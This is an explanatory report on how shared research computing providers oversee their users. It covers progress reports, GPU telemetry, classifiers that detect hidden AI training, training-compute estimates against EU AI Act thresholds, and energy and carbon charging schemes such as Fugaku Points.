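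Publications can also reveal that a project used its award for other work. EuroHPC JU requires users to acknowledge its machines in set wording that includes the project's identification number. Staff can search for that number, and if it appears in a paper about chatbots when the award was for protein research, they have written evidence of a possible breach. There may be an innocent explanation, since research groups often paste the same acknowledgement into everything they publish. The search will mostly catch people who thought they were doing nothing wrong, such as a student who used spare compute hours for a second paper and acknowledged the award, because someone who knows that the work breaks the rules will leave the number out.

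A written report is also of some use if staff later learn what a team really ran. PetaSC bans misrepresentation in reports as well as applications, so a false report is a further breach and makes it harder for the team to plead a misunderstanding. An omission is more awkward for the provider, as a made-up case shows.

### A truthful report that leaves something out

Imagine a university group with 10,000 node-hours to train a model that predicts how strongly drug molecules bind to proteins. In its proposal, the group planned 40 full training runs of 200 node-hours each and set aside the remaining 2,000 for tests. It reaches its target after 26 runs. Meanwhile, a postdoctoral researcher uses 2,000 node-hours to train a language model for a friend's start-up.

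| Use | Planned node-hours | Actual node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full training runs | 8,000 | 5,200 |
| Tests | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Runs that crashed | 0 | 1,300 |
| Start-up's language model | 0 | 2,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The PI accurately reports that the group completed 26 training runs, beat the previous best model, posted a preprint, released the weights and used its whole allocation. The PI may not know about the start-up, having seen only a total from the scheduler and a good result from the team.

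A careful reader could still notice that 2,800 node-hours are unexplained. Twenty-six runs at 200 node-hours each come to 5,200, which leaves 4,800, but the proposal allowed only 2,000 for tests. When staff ask about the difference, the PI answers that many runs crashed, which is also true, and that the group tested more than it had planned, which the PI believes. Both are common in research, so the side project goes unnoticed.

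Questioning every team with a gap like this wouldn't help much either. Suppose that 5 of 100 projects hide a side project of this size, and that a third of the other 95 show an equally large gap because of crashes and false starts. Staff would then question about 37 teams to reach the 5, and all 37 would have a plausible answer. These proportions are invented, but the same difficulty arises wherever failed runs are common and side projects are rare.

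The form could be improved by asking for node-hours by task, next to the figures in the proposal. The PI would then have to find out where 2,000 node-hours went or sign a number that nobody had checked. Most PIs would ask the team, and the postdoctoral researcher would have to lie to a colleague, which is harder than staying quiet. The colleague can also ask to see the model. For a stronger check, the provider needs evidence that the team didn't write, so it has to compare the answer with its own usage records.

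### How many users report at all

EuroHPC JU, ACCESS and the NAIRR Pilot don't appear to publish the share of projects that report on time. The closest evidence is a slide on which EuroHPC JU advises applicants to "Submit your Final Reports on time", alongside tips on templates and technical tests. Some reports are probably late, but the slide doesn't show how many.

Medicine has much better data on whether people report their results. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the trial's main outcome. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,327 trials that were probably subject to the law and had ended between 2008 and 2012. Sponsors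 posted results on time for 13.4% of these trials and had posted them for 38.3% by September 2013.

A more precise regulation took effect in January 2017. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covered 4,209 trials due to report under the new rules. Of these, 40.9% had reported within the year and 63.8% had reported at all. The threefold rise in punctual reporting is approximate because the two studies selected their trials differently.

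Fines can't explain the rise, because the Food and Drug Administration, the agency responsible, had not imposed any by then. It sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021. Clearer rules probably helped. Public pressure may have helped too, since outsiders could use the register to count overdue trials and name the sponsors. But DeVito and colleagues found no further improvement after July 2018, when well over half of results were still late or missing. These figures therefore compare reporting under a vague duty with reporting under a clearer one, and don't show how sponsors report when they expect fines.

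British funders, which collect research outcomes through an online system called Researchfish, are in a position closer to that of a compute provider. UK research councils have backed the system's annual return with penalties that include withholding grant payments and refusing new applications. Like EuroHPC JU, they control something that researchers are likely to want again. Even high compliance would prove little about how researchers spent their grants, because a researcher with no outcomes can comply by declaring none.

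It seems safe to conclude from the trials that a written duty alone doesn't produce reports, even when the law provides for large fines. But the trial reporting rates are a poor guide to shared AI compute, because a drug company may have commercial reasons to bury a failed trial, and posting trial results takes far more work than writing a three-page report. Many compute users also apply again at the next call, so a bar on new applications should be a stronger incentive to report than a fine that nobody collects. On the other hand, anyone can look up an overdue trial, while only EuroHPC JU can see that a EuroHPC report is missing. All of these figures count reports that arrived. They don't measure whether the reports were accurate, or whether having to write one kept anybody from misusing the resource.

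### The burden on small teams, and the case for short reports

Researchers' complaints about reporting are partly justified. A NAIRR final report may run to three pages, as long as the proposal for a full-scale award. A large laboratory can give this work to a project manager, but in a small one it falls to the person who also writes the code. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors with many trials were much more likely to comply with reporting rules than those with few, probably because they have staff and routines for it. If compute reporting follows the same pattern, a strict penalty would fall hardest on small groups that used their hours properly. Heavy-handedness can also damage relations with researchers. When academics criticised the company behind Researchfish on Twitter in 2022, it replied that it had shared its concerns with their funders. It later apologised.

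The choice of what to count matters as much as the length of the form. The Canadian report asks for outcomes such as the number of papers that acknowledge the platform, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RPP Progress Report submission period*. Papers are easy to count, but a group that knows its renewal depends on them will prefer safe projects and split one result into two articles. A team also gets no credit under this measure for using its allocation to show that a promising method doesn't work, even though the result saves others from using compute on the same test.

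The Canadian programme expects the hours a team uses to stay within 50% of its estimate, and a team that falls below this range may lose part of the next year's allocation. The rule discourages applicants from asking for far more than they need. But it also gives a team that is behind in the autumn a reason to run pointless jobs to raise its usage, which is the kind of waste that reporting is supposed to expose.

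Short, staged reports answer part of the complaint, and they let the provider act before the hours are gone, which a long final report can't. A NAIRR team whose project has drifted from its proposal can say so at six months, when staff can still approve the new direction or reclaim the time for someone in the queue. At one month, many PIs will have little to describe, because getting a team onto its machine takes one to three weeks, but the update can still reveal that a PI hasn't logged in at all and may need help or may no longer need the award.

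An update of two or three paragraphs takes perhaps half an hour to write, and a PI who writes these updates has most of the final report already drafted. Like the emails that Denmark's P1 sends its users, the updates won't stop a liar, but they give the much larger number of users who have just strayed from the plan a chance to say so.

US federal research agencies share a format for progress reports on ordinary grants. According to NSF's *Research Performance Progress Reports*, the format is meant to reduce the effort for recipients and make results easier to compare. A compute provider could shorten its own form by filling in what it already knows, such as the hours used and the members' names. The PI would then only have to explain which tasks used the hours, what changed from the proposal, and what the team found, including what didn't work.

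## Monitoring: what the provider can see of a job

Staff can compare a PI's report with usage records. In the hypothetical drug-binding project, the PI attributed a gap of 2,800 node-hours to crashed runs and extra tests. Staff could work out from the scheduler's list that crashed jobs used only 1,300 node-hours and that one postdoctoral researcher's login used at least 2,000. Those figures would justify asking the PI a more specific question, but staff still couldn't tell that the researcher was training a language model for a friend's start-up.

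### How a usage record builds up

The user supplies the first information the provider sees about a job. *Discoverer Use Policy (DUP)* (Kolev, 2026) requires every production job on Discoverer to include the project's account name, the section of the machine it will run on and a "meaningful" job name. For GPU jobs, users must also state how many GPUs they are requesting.

When the job starts, the scheduler adds the start time and the servers it assigned to the job's record. When the job ends, it adds the running time and a final state, such as completed, failed or out of time. Slurm can keep a record like this for every job and for each step within a job. The final state is only a rough guide, because "failed" means the program stopped with an error code, whatever the cause.

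Providers then convert running time into the units of the allocation. Discoverer's *Computational resources allocation and accounting* gives the example of a job that used 100,102,023 thread-seconds (a thread is the smallest share of a processor that the scheduler counts). Dividing by 3,600 gives thread-hours, and dividing again by the 256 threads in one server gives 108.6 node-hours. The calculation uses reserved time, so a job that does nothing uses as much of the project's allocation as one that works at full speed.

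To find out whether the hardware did anything, a provider needs separate software that reads the counters and sensors in each GPU. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (Cornelius, Cross and colleagues, 2025) analyses such readings from Polaris, a supercomputer with 560 servers at Argonne National Laboratory. Software on Polaris records each GPU's activity, memory and power every five seconds, and it produced 3.2 billion rows of data in 2024. Each row has a time and a server name but no job number, so the researchers had to look up which job held that server at that moment.

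A provider that loses the link between jobs and GPUs can't attribute its readings to anyone. Sheinberg and colleagues monitored Princeton University's cluster for several months but analysed only the last ten days, because they had exact matches between jobs and GPUs only for that period. Their software checked each GPU ten times a second, using only about 0.9% of one processor core and 1.5 gigabytes of storage a day on each server.

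| Part of the record | What staff can learn from it | What they can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Account and login | Which project pays and who submitted the job | Who benefits from the work |
| Processors and duration | How much of the allocation the job used | Whether the processors did anything |
| GPU activity | How busy the chips were | What they calculated |
| Memory | How much room the model and data took up | What the model and data were |
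| Network traffic | Whether servers worked together, and how much data left the machine | What the data contained, unless staff inspect the traffic |
| Power | How hard the chips worked | What the result is for |

Few providers publish a full list of what they collect, and coverage varies. The sample output in Discoverer's guide shows zeros for energy because the accounting system doesn't track it. The guide mainly covers Discoverer's older cluster, which has no GPUs.

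### From signals to a type of workload

Training a neural network repeats the same three operations many thousands of times. The program runs a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), calculates how each weight should change (the backward pass), and updates the weights. Inference, or using a finished model, needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much as inference on it. The repetition in training makes power use and network traffic rise and fall in a regular pattern.

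Sheinberg and colleagues concluded from an electrical engineering job's resource use, without reading any code or data, that it was "likely doing AI training". The job ran on 16 GPUs in four servers for 12 hours, and its activity repeated every seven seconds. In each cycle, the servers filled their network links for about two seconds, and the GPUs sat idle for one. Memory use stayed flat at about half.

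A regular pulse of network traffic doesn't prove that a job is training an AI model. A neuroscience job on the same cluster also had bursts of traffic about once a minute, within a longer cycle of 17 minutes. Large simulations can look like training because their servers also exchange results at regular intervals. Simulations often need more precise arithmetic than AI models, so knowing which circuits on the chip are busy helps tell the two apart. Inference for the public tends to rise and fall with demand and sends a steady stream of answers out of the building. Cryptocurrency mining usually keeps each GPU busy at a constant level, with little traffic between GPUs.

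*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers could use signs like these to help governments enforce rules on the most powerful AI models. It says that providers already hold most of the information needed to establish what type of workload a customer is running and how much computation it has used. In six interviews, commercial providers said they often already collected such technical readings to improve their services.

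Heim and colleagues proposed that a provider look only at customers with enough hardware to train a leading model, which in 2024 meant tens of thousands of chips. The provider would verify who those customers were and ask them what they intended to run. An automatic classifier would then check the answers against the usage records, and staff would investigate doubtful cases. Heim and colleagues accepted that a provider couldn't verify which dataset or model a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

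That limit is a bigger problem for a university or public centre than for a government trying to detect very large training runs. Public centres usually allow training, and their rules depend on what the model is for. A classifier might catch a team that won time for climate simulations and trained a chatbot instead. But in the drug-binding group, it would correctly label both the approved work and the side project as training.

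### Tests of automatic classification

Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using data from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They doubted that such results would carry over to commercial data centres, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, with more uniform software and hardware than real customers use. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if a false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

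Accuracy has since improved, but researchers still test on their own jobs. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia GPUs can supply once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight GPUs at a time. The runs covered training, inference, simulation, mining, video processing and idle GPUs.

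The classifier used 30-second stretches of data to judge whether a GPU was training a model, and it was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest. Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2% both as a result for their whole collection, which includes deliberately disguised training, and as a baseline for ordinary jobs, so it isn't clear how hard the test was. When they left one ordinary workload at a time out of the classifier's training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy averaged 97.6%.

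These runs averaged less than three minutes each (about 65 hours in total), while about a quarter of Princeton's jobs lasted more than eight hours. Long jobs pause to load data, save their progress and test the model, which gives a classifier more chances to make a mistake. Staff could reduce the errors by combining many stretches from one job, but this helps little if a harmless program looks like training the whole time.

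Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured power from outside the chip by clamping a probe around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200. They took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for AI models it had not been trained on. The weight update was the most recognisable part of training, because it depends mainly on memory speed and causes a brief dip in power.

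Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete update, which nobody can ensure on a shared cluster. The 16-GPU job at Princeton took seven seconds per cycle, so a five-second recording could miss the update altogether. Longer recordings would fix this, but the 97% figure doesn't apply to jobs like that one until somebody tests it.

They used an external probe because whoever runs a machine can falsify its software's readings. A university that monitors its own users has less need for a probe, since ordinary users don't control the monitoring software. A probe would matter more to a government that wanted to check the provider.

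A determined user may also be able to disguise a workload. Both teams tried this and found that it slowed training, but their classifiers missed some of the disguised runs. Classifier results from users who aren't hiding anything are therefore a best case.

### Estimating training compute

Staff can estimate how much computation went into a model without knowing what kind of model it is:

training compute ≈ GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

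One million GPU-hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation, come to 1,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. Peak operations per second is the most arithmetic the chip can do, and utilisation is the share of that peak the job achieves.

The EU AI Act uses the same unit. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model that generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. The million-hour run is well above the lower figure and about a seventh of the higher one.

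| Use of shared compute | GPU-hours | Operations at 10^15 per second and 40% | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 GPUs for a week, as on Marlowe | 32,256 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 0.5% |
| Run that reaches the Commission's lower figure | About 69,000 | 10^23 | 1% |
| Worked example | 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 14% |
| Largest British Open Access award | 1,400,000 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 20% |
| All 5,448 chips of Isambard-AI for 53 days | About 6.9 million | 10^25 | 100% |

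At these rates, no single award under the British scheme could take a new model past the higher threshold, but a fairly ordinary award could reach the lower one. A provider can calculate this before the project starts from the size of the award alone.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the utilisation figure, which is easy to get wrong. The standard Nvidia utilisation reading is unsuitable because it can show 100% for a barely used chip. Staff who put 100% into the formula for a run that achieves 40% of the chip's peak arithmetic would overstate the result by a factor of 2.5. The estimate also depends on the number format, because an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The scheduler doesn't record which format a job uses.

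An example from Heim and colleagues shows how much such estimates can vary. They estimated that 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order that has since lapsed, would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a peak of 10^15 operations per second per chip, the formula gives 1.6 × 10^26 for the same run. A difference of that size hardly matters for a project at 1% of a threshold, but it could determine whether a project near the threshold is counted as over it.

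A project's total compute use is also an upper limit on what went into any one model there, because it includes tests, crashed runs and other work. The total can still be too low for the model as a whole, because the Act counts all the computation used in training and a team may have done part of it on another provider's machine. Heim and colleagues therefore recommended that providers look at how fast a customer is using compute as well as the total.

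### Why rare breaches produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs in a year and 20 of them break the rules. Its detector catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of compliant jobs. It will flag 19 breaches and about 1,000 compliant jobs, so fewer than 2% of the flagged jobs are breaches. At ten minutes a job, one person would need about a month to review them all.

The detector in this example sounds very good, but most of its alarms are false because breaches are so rare. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02%. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right in 97% of its alarms, but most of their runs were training. If training made up only 1% of what a provider monitored, about a quarter of the alarms would be correct at the same error rates. They suggest that compute providers set a stricter threshold than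 a regulator would, to avoid flagging legitimate customers. A stricter threshold also misses more breaches.

A second detector helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would cut the list to 18 mining jobs and about 10 harmless ones. Two detectors that read the same GPU are unlikely to be that independent, because a harmless program that resembles mining in its power use probably resembles it in its memory use too. The project's proposal is a better second check because it comes from a different source. If the team wrote there that it would run long, steady calculations on single GPUs, staff can cross those jobs off the list.

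Filtering by size works even better when the provider is looking for large training runs. Of the 7,399 jobs at Princeton, 343 used more than one GPU and only seven ran on more than one server. A reviewer could have examined all seven by hand, without a classifier. Filtering by size doesn't help find small breaches, and most of the side projects that worry a university are small.

Given these numbers, an alarm justifies asking the PI about the job but is weak grounds for suspending an account. Automatic suspension would penalize about 50 legitimate jobs for each one that broke the rules, and the provider would soon lose the goodwill of the researchers whose cooperation it needs.

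### What monitoring finds about waste

Idle hardware is common, so a provider looking for waste will get a much smaller share of false alarms than one looking for something rare. Idleness is also simpler to detect. A reading that shows a GPU did nothing for eight hours is seldom wrong, although it doesn't show why the GPU was idle.

Flagging every job that leaves its GPUs idle would give staff too many trivial cases. About 18% of the Princeton jobs never used their GPUs, and most of those lasted less than a minute. These short jobs together took 0.02% of the reserved time, and nearly all finished successfully. They were probably tiny tasks or jobs that requested a GPU by mistake. Most of the loss came from about 45 idle jobs that ran longer than eight hours. Providers can flag only jobs like these, then warn the users or cancel the jobs automatically.

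Bad guesses about running time are harder to fix. Only about a fifth of the Princeton jobs had a requested duration within a factor of two of what they needed, and the scheduler stopped 34% at their time limit. Some users let this happen on purpose, because their program saves its progress and can resume in the next job. Others lose hours of work, but the usage record shows the same final state in both cases.

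Cornelius and colleagues found similar underuse on Polaris, where jobs are much larger, each taking at least ten servers. About three quarters of the jobs used their GPUs for half of the running time or less, and nearly 90% read or wrote GPU memory for less than a quarter of the time. The four GPUs in a server can draw 1,600 watts together, but jobs typically drew about 400. The GPUs would have drawn about 200 watts while idle.

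The Polaris figures probably overstate GPU use, because they come from the standard Nvidia reading. Like the Princeton data, they cover general research computing in 2024, so neither study measures how efficiently people train AI models today. In more than 90% of Polaris jobs, all of a job's servers used their GPUs to a similar degree, so a provider could learn most of what it needs by monitoring one server per job.

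### Why low use is weak evidence of bad intent

Much of the waste has ordinary causes. Polaris gives every job whole servers, so a program written for one GPU leaves the other three idle even when the user is acting in good faith. People also reserve a GPU to debug their code and spend most of the session reading and typing.

*Operational Strategies for Non-Disruptive Scheduling Transitions in Production HPC Systems* (MacLachlan, Creech and colleagues, 2026) describes a less innocent habit on Pegasus, George Washington University's cluster, which also used to assign whole servers. Some jobs occupied a GPU server for days while barely using its GPUs. Users had put ordinary processor work there because it would start sooner. The median wait was 81 minutes for the GPU servers and 277 minutes for the others. This was inconsiderate to people who needed a GPU, but it was a reasonable response to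 the queue, and nothing suggests that the work itself was unapproved.

The university responded by changing the scheduler so that users could request part of a server. It also used graphs of idle GPUs in meetings to help users write better requests. The median wait for jobs submitted in the new way fell to about three minutes. Part of that fall may be because the old and new groups of jobs differed in size and mix.

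Low use is also weak evidence of a breach because it is common. An observation multiplies the odds of a breach by the ratio between how often it occurs in jobs that break the rules and how often it occurs in jobs that follow them. Half of the single-GPU jobs at Princeton barely used their chips. If nearly all of those jobs followed the rules, then even if every job that broke them had equally low use, the ratio would be 1 to 0.5, and the odds would only double. In the example with 20 breaches among 100,000 jobs, the chance of a breach would rise from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500.

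Low GPU use may be a sign that a job is not being run for profit. Someone who mines coins or trains a model for a start-up wants as much from the GPU as possible, so their jobs should look busier than average. A provider that searched only for idle hardware would catch careless students and miss people using its machines for profit.

### Who sees the records, and the case for privacy

On Discoverer, other users can see much more than each project's total. Kolev states that job records stay attributable to individual usernames, which the operators normally build from a person's first initial and family name. Users can get an anonymous username only by asking for one when they join. Everyone with an account can view the queue, so a colleague or a competitor can see when a named researcher's jobs run and what the researcher called them.

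This openness makes it harder to hide work under another project's account, which PetaSC forbids. PetaSC also bans users from harvesting the accounting database in bulk. But a company that shares the machine with its rivals has reason to be uneasy. Discoverer's GPU cluster uses H200s, so anyone who can see how many GPU-hours a company has used can estimate its training compute with the training-compute formula. A "meaningful" job name could also reveal an unannounced product.

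PetaSC could keep most of the benefit by showing other users the project totals and letting only staff and the project's members see usernames and job names. It could also protect users by deleting individual job records after six months, as its policy allows, while keeping the totals.

Staff have wider powers than fellow users. Kolev limits monitoring to what operations, security and accounting require, and allows staff to inspect stored data if the law, a contractual audit right or a substantiated security concern calls for it. The rules on network traffic are looser. PetaSC may analyse the content and destination of traffic when necessary to protect the machine or enforce its policy. This might surprise researchers who know that nobody routinely opens their project's files.

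Rahman and Tajdari answer the privacy objection by noting that their nine readings don't include model weights, training data or code. This makes their method far less intrusive than opening files, which should satisfy most customers. But physical signals can still reveal private information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers recovered the design and weights of neural networks from such signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text. A provider can greatly reduce this risk by keeping only coarse readings, because one power reading a second contains much less detail than ten million a second.

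Coarse readings also slow jobs down less. Rahman and Tajdari describe an alternative method that reads detailed counters for each small program on the GPU and makes jobs run 13 to 54 times as long. That would be impractical on a busy cluster, even if users had no privacy objections.

Heim and colleagues conceded that some technical data could expose details of a customer's work, and wanted providers to state in their terms what data they collect, how they store it and what they use it for. To check facts that usage records don't show, such as which dataset a team trained on, they suggested confidential computing, which uses a protected area of the chip to prove a chosen fact about a job without revealing anything else. In 2024 nobody had fully validated it for such checks in working data centres. For now, a research centre that needs to know about a dataset can ask the PI to show it, which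 takes less work and gives the PI a chance to explain.

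## Energy and carbon disclosure

Power readings help staff guess what type of work a job is doing. They also show how much electricity the job uses, which providers can use to calculate its carbon emissions. A provider can report the figure to the user, publish it or base a charge on it. Publication mostly puts pressure on whoever runs the building, while a charge affects the person who decides what to run and on which machine.

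### From watts to carbon

The calculation starts with the processors. Intel and AMD chips keep a count of the energy they use, and Nvidia GPUs report their power. These readings leave out parts such as fans and disks, so some servers also have a controller that measures the whole machine. If several jobs share a server, software has to divide the total between them. Kamatar, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Core Hours and Carbon Credits*, did this with a model that related each program's activity on the processor to the measured power. They assumed that each job had whole GPUs to itself, so they didn't have to divide a GPU's power between jobs.

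The building also needs electricity for cooling and power conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so at a PUE of 1.2 each kilowatt-hour of computing needs another 0.2 for overhead. The provider multiplies the total energy use, including this overhead, by the grid's carbon intensity, which is the weight of greenhouse gases that power generation emits per kilowatt-hour. It can then add embodied carbon, a share of the emissions from making the machine.

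In the hypothetical drug-binding group, the postdoctoral researcher spent 2,000 node-hours on a start-up's language model. Suppose each server draws 2.4 kilowatts on average, its manufacture emitted 3,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and it will run for five years (43,800 hours).

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy at the servers | 2,000 hours × 2.4 kW | 4,800 kWh |
| Energy including overhead | 4,800 kWh × 1.2 | 5,760 kWh |
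| Emissions from electricity | 5,760 kWh × 0.2 kg per kWh | 1,152 kg |
| Share of manufacturing | 2,000 hours × 3,000 kg ÷ 43,800 hours | 137 kg |
| Total | 1,152 kg + 137 kg | 1,289 kg |

The grid affects emissions more than anything else in this table. The GPU servers that Kamatar and colleagues tested ran on electricity with a carbon intensity of 53 grams per kilowatt-hour, while one American site in their simulations averaged 502 grams. The same training run would cause about 300 kilograms of emissions from electricity on the cleaner grid and 2,900 on the other. A project's carbon total depends more on where the machine is than on how carefully the team used it, so energy is the better measure for comparing users.

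### What users know about their consumption

Kamatar and colleagues surveyed people who submit jobs to research supercomputers or write code for them. They received 316 responses, mostly from Europe and North America, but only 192 people completed at least 90% of the questions. Of those who answered, 73% knew how many node-hours their jobs used and 27% knew how much energy. Similarly, 70% had taken steps to reduce their node-hours and 30% to reduce their energy use. Among the people who had tried to save energy, 39% didn't know how much they were using, so they couldn't have known whether their efforts worked.

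Users mostly watch their allocation, which providers usually measure in node-hours, because running out can stop their work. More than 80% were at least mildly concerned about finishing their jobs within it. When choosing a machine, 46% considered performance very important, while 12% said the same of energy efficiency. Yet more than 70% had access to at least four machines, so many could have picked a more efficient one.

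The survey went out through user groups and computing facilities, and people who care about energy were probably more likely to answer, so awareness among all users may be even lower. The survey covered research computing in general, so it doesn't show whether people who train AI models know more than people who run weather simulations.

A provider can give users energy data with little effort. On Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, users can ask for a file of statistics with each job. RIKEN's *Executing high performance and energy efficient jobs on supercomputer Fugaku* (2025) includes an example showing average power of 142.9 watts and energy use of 4.28 watt-hours per server. Users can also look up their group's running total at any time. But knowing the total gives them no reason to reduce it if efficient and wasteful jobs use up the allocation at the same rate.

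### Charging for energy

Kamatar and colleagues proposed making energy the unit of an allocation. A project would receive a number of kilowatt-hours that it could spend on any of several machines, and each job would cost:

energy charge = (measured energy + duration × maximum rated power) / 2

The second term is there because a user who reserves a GPU keeps everyone else off it. If the charge covered only measured energy, leaving a reserved GPU idle would cost the user very little, however long the queue. Averaging the two terms charges users for both the energy they use and the capacity they keep from others.

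If a user reserves a GPU with a maximum rating of 700 watts for 100 hours and runs it at full power, the charge is 70 kilowatt-hours. If the GPU sits idle at 100 watts, the charge is the average of the 10 kilowatt-hours it uses and the 70 it could have used, or 40. That is 57% of the full-power charge, whereas ordinary node-hour accounting would charge the same for both. Charging less for idle jobs than for busy ones is a drawback on a cluster like Princeton's, where idle and barely used GPUs were the main form of waste.

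Kamatar and colleagues compared charging methods by running a Cholesky decomposition, a standard calculation that splits a matrix into simpler parts, on four machines with different processors. Each price in this table is relative to that of the cheapest machine under the same method. The peak-performance price multiplies processor time by the machine's top speed, similar to how ACCESS charges.

| Machine | Running time (seconds) | Energy (joules) | Peak-performance price | Energy charge | Carbon charge |
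|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 5.20 | 18.3 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cascade Lake | 4.68 | 35.8 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Ice Lake | 4.60 | 19.8 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Zen3 | 5.65 | 16.8 | 1.36 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

The peak-performance price makes Cascade Lake the cheapest choice, although it used more than twice as much energy as Zen3, so a user trying to stretch an allocation would pick the least efficient machine. The energy charge makes Cascade Lake the most expensive by a wide margin. Zen3 used the least energy but costs slightly more than the desktop because its maximum power rating is higher.

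The same calculation on Nvidia GPUs showed that one A100, from 2021, finished 6% sooner than one V100, from 2019, but used 60% more energy. Eight A100s were the fastest option but used about twice as much energy as two older P100s, for which both new charges were lowest. Kamatar and colleagues explained that this job couldn't use all of a new chip because of data transfers and steps that had to wait for one another. Training a large neural network usually uses much more of a new chip's capacity, so the ranking could be different for AI work.

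They also simulated 142,380 jobs on four machines, based on energy records from two real clusters. A simulated user who always chose the machine with the lowest energy charge did 28% more work on the same budget than one who always chose the earliest finish. For the whole set of jobs, the user who chose the earliest finish consumed 48% more electricity. Users who chose the machine with the lowest charge unless another could finish in half the time completed 100,000 jobs as quickly as those who always chose the earliest finish.

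### The trouble with charging for carbon

The carbon charge adds the machine's manufacture to the emissions from its electricity:

carbon charge = measured energy × grid carbon intensity at that time + duration × hourly share of embodied carbon

Each year, Kamatar and colleagues assign 40% of a machine's remaining embodied carbon to its users, rather than spreading the total evenly over the machine's life, so early users receive the largest share. In the example, the start-up's language model would account for 274 kilograms of manufacturing carbon on a new server and 36 kilograms on the same server in its fifth year. They reason that people who insist on the latest hardware cause providers to buy it, while people who accept older machines let providers keep them longer.

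They acknowledge an objection from Bashir and colleagues, who argue that manufacturing emissions have already happened, so users should choose the machine with the lowest emissions from electricity. The simulation partly supports this objection. Users who minimised the carbon charge consumed 50% more electricity than users who minimised the energy charge, and caused nearly twice the emissions from electricity. They avoided the newest and most efficient machine because its embodied carbon raised the charge for using it. Their total under the carbon formula was still 29% lower, but that saving is real only if their choices eventually lead providers to buy fewer machines.

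A provider that wants to cut its electricity use should prefer the energy charge. The one clear advantage of carbon accounting is that it can move flexible work to cleaner hours. When Kamatar and colleagues put the four machines on grids with a lot of renewable power, the cheapest place to run a job changed during the day.

### An experiment with prices and information

Kamatar and colleagues built a web game to test whether real people would respond. Each player took the role of a scientist with a deadline, a limited allocation and a list of jobs, and scheduled each job by dragging it onto one of four machines. All players had the same jobs. Each job also had a random priority label with no stated meaning, which gave players something to weigh besides time, cost and energy.

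The game assigned players at random to one of three versions. In the control version, a job's cost depended on its running time and the player saw nothing about energy. The second version kept the same prices but displayed each job's energy use. The third used the energy charge. Players kept their version for two rounds and then received a random one for each later round. The researchers discarded everyone's first round as practice, which left 207 rounds from 90 people. They then removed 15 rounds that had lasted less than a minute.

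| Version | Average energy use | Average jobs finished | Energy divided by jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price based on time | 3,262 kWh | 14.5 | 225 kWh |
| Price based on time, energy displayed | 3,142 kWh | 14.9 | 211 kWh |
| Energy charge | 1,928 kWh | 9.7 | 199 kWh |

Kamatar and colleagues found that displaying energy use made no significant difference, while charging players for it cut consumption by about 40% compared with either of the other versions. But players charged for energy also finished about a third fewer jobs. The researchers had tried to give them an equivalent budget, but they could not convert time to energy exactly, and the energy budget evidently covered less work.

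Dividing average energy by average jobs gives a smaller saving of 12% against the control version and 6% against the version with the energy display. This comparison is rough because the jobs differed in size. Kamatar and colleagues compared players who had finished the same number of jobs, which is a better test, and found that those charged for energy still used significantly less. These players didn't avoid energy-hungry jobs. For 16 of the 20 jobs, average energy use was lowest under the energy charge, which suggests that players moved their work to more efficient machines. The charge therefore changed behaviour, but much of the 40% saving came from doing less work.

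The finding about information comes from a narrow setting. Players who saw their energy use had nothing to gain by reducing it, no colleagues to compare themselves with and only a few minutes to take an interest. A research group that receives a monthly statement might behave differently. The players were also volunteers with no real research at stake, and many played several rounds, so the 207 rounds are not all independent observations. Even so, few experiments in this field assign people at random and separate the effect of a price from the effect of displaying energy use.

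### Fugaku Points

Fugaku offers evidence from a working machine. The research institute RIKEN runs it in Kobe, with 158,976 servers and no GPUs, mostly for general scientific computing. Electricity prices rose to nearly twice their 2019 level in early 2023, and that April RIKEN began to reward groups whose jobs drew less power than average. Solorzano, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Sustainable HPC*, studied the scheme's first year. A group earns points according to this formula:

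points = node-hours used × (standard power − group's average power) / standard power

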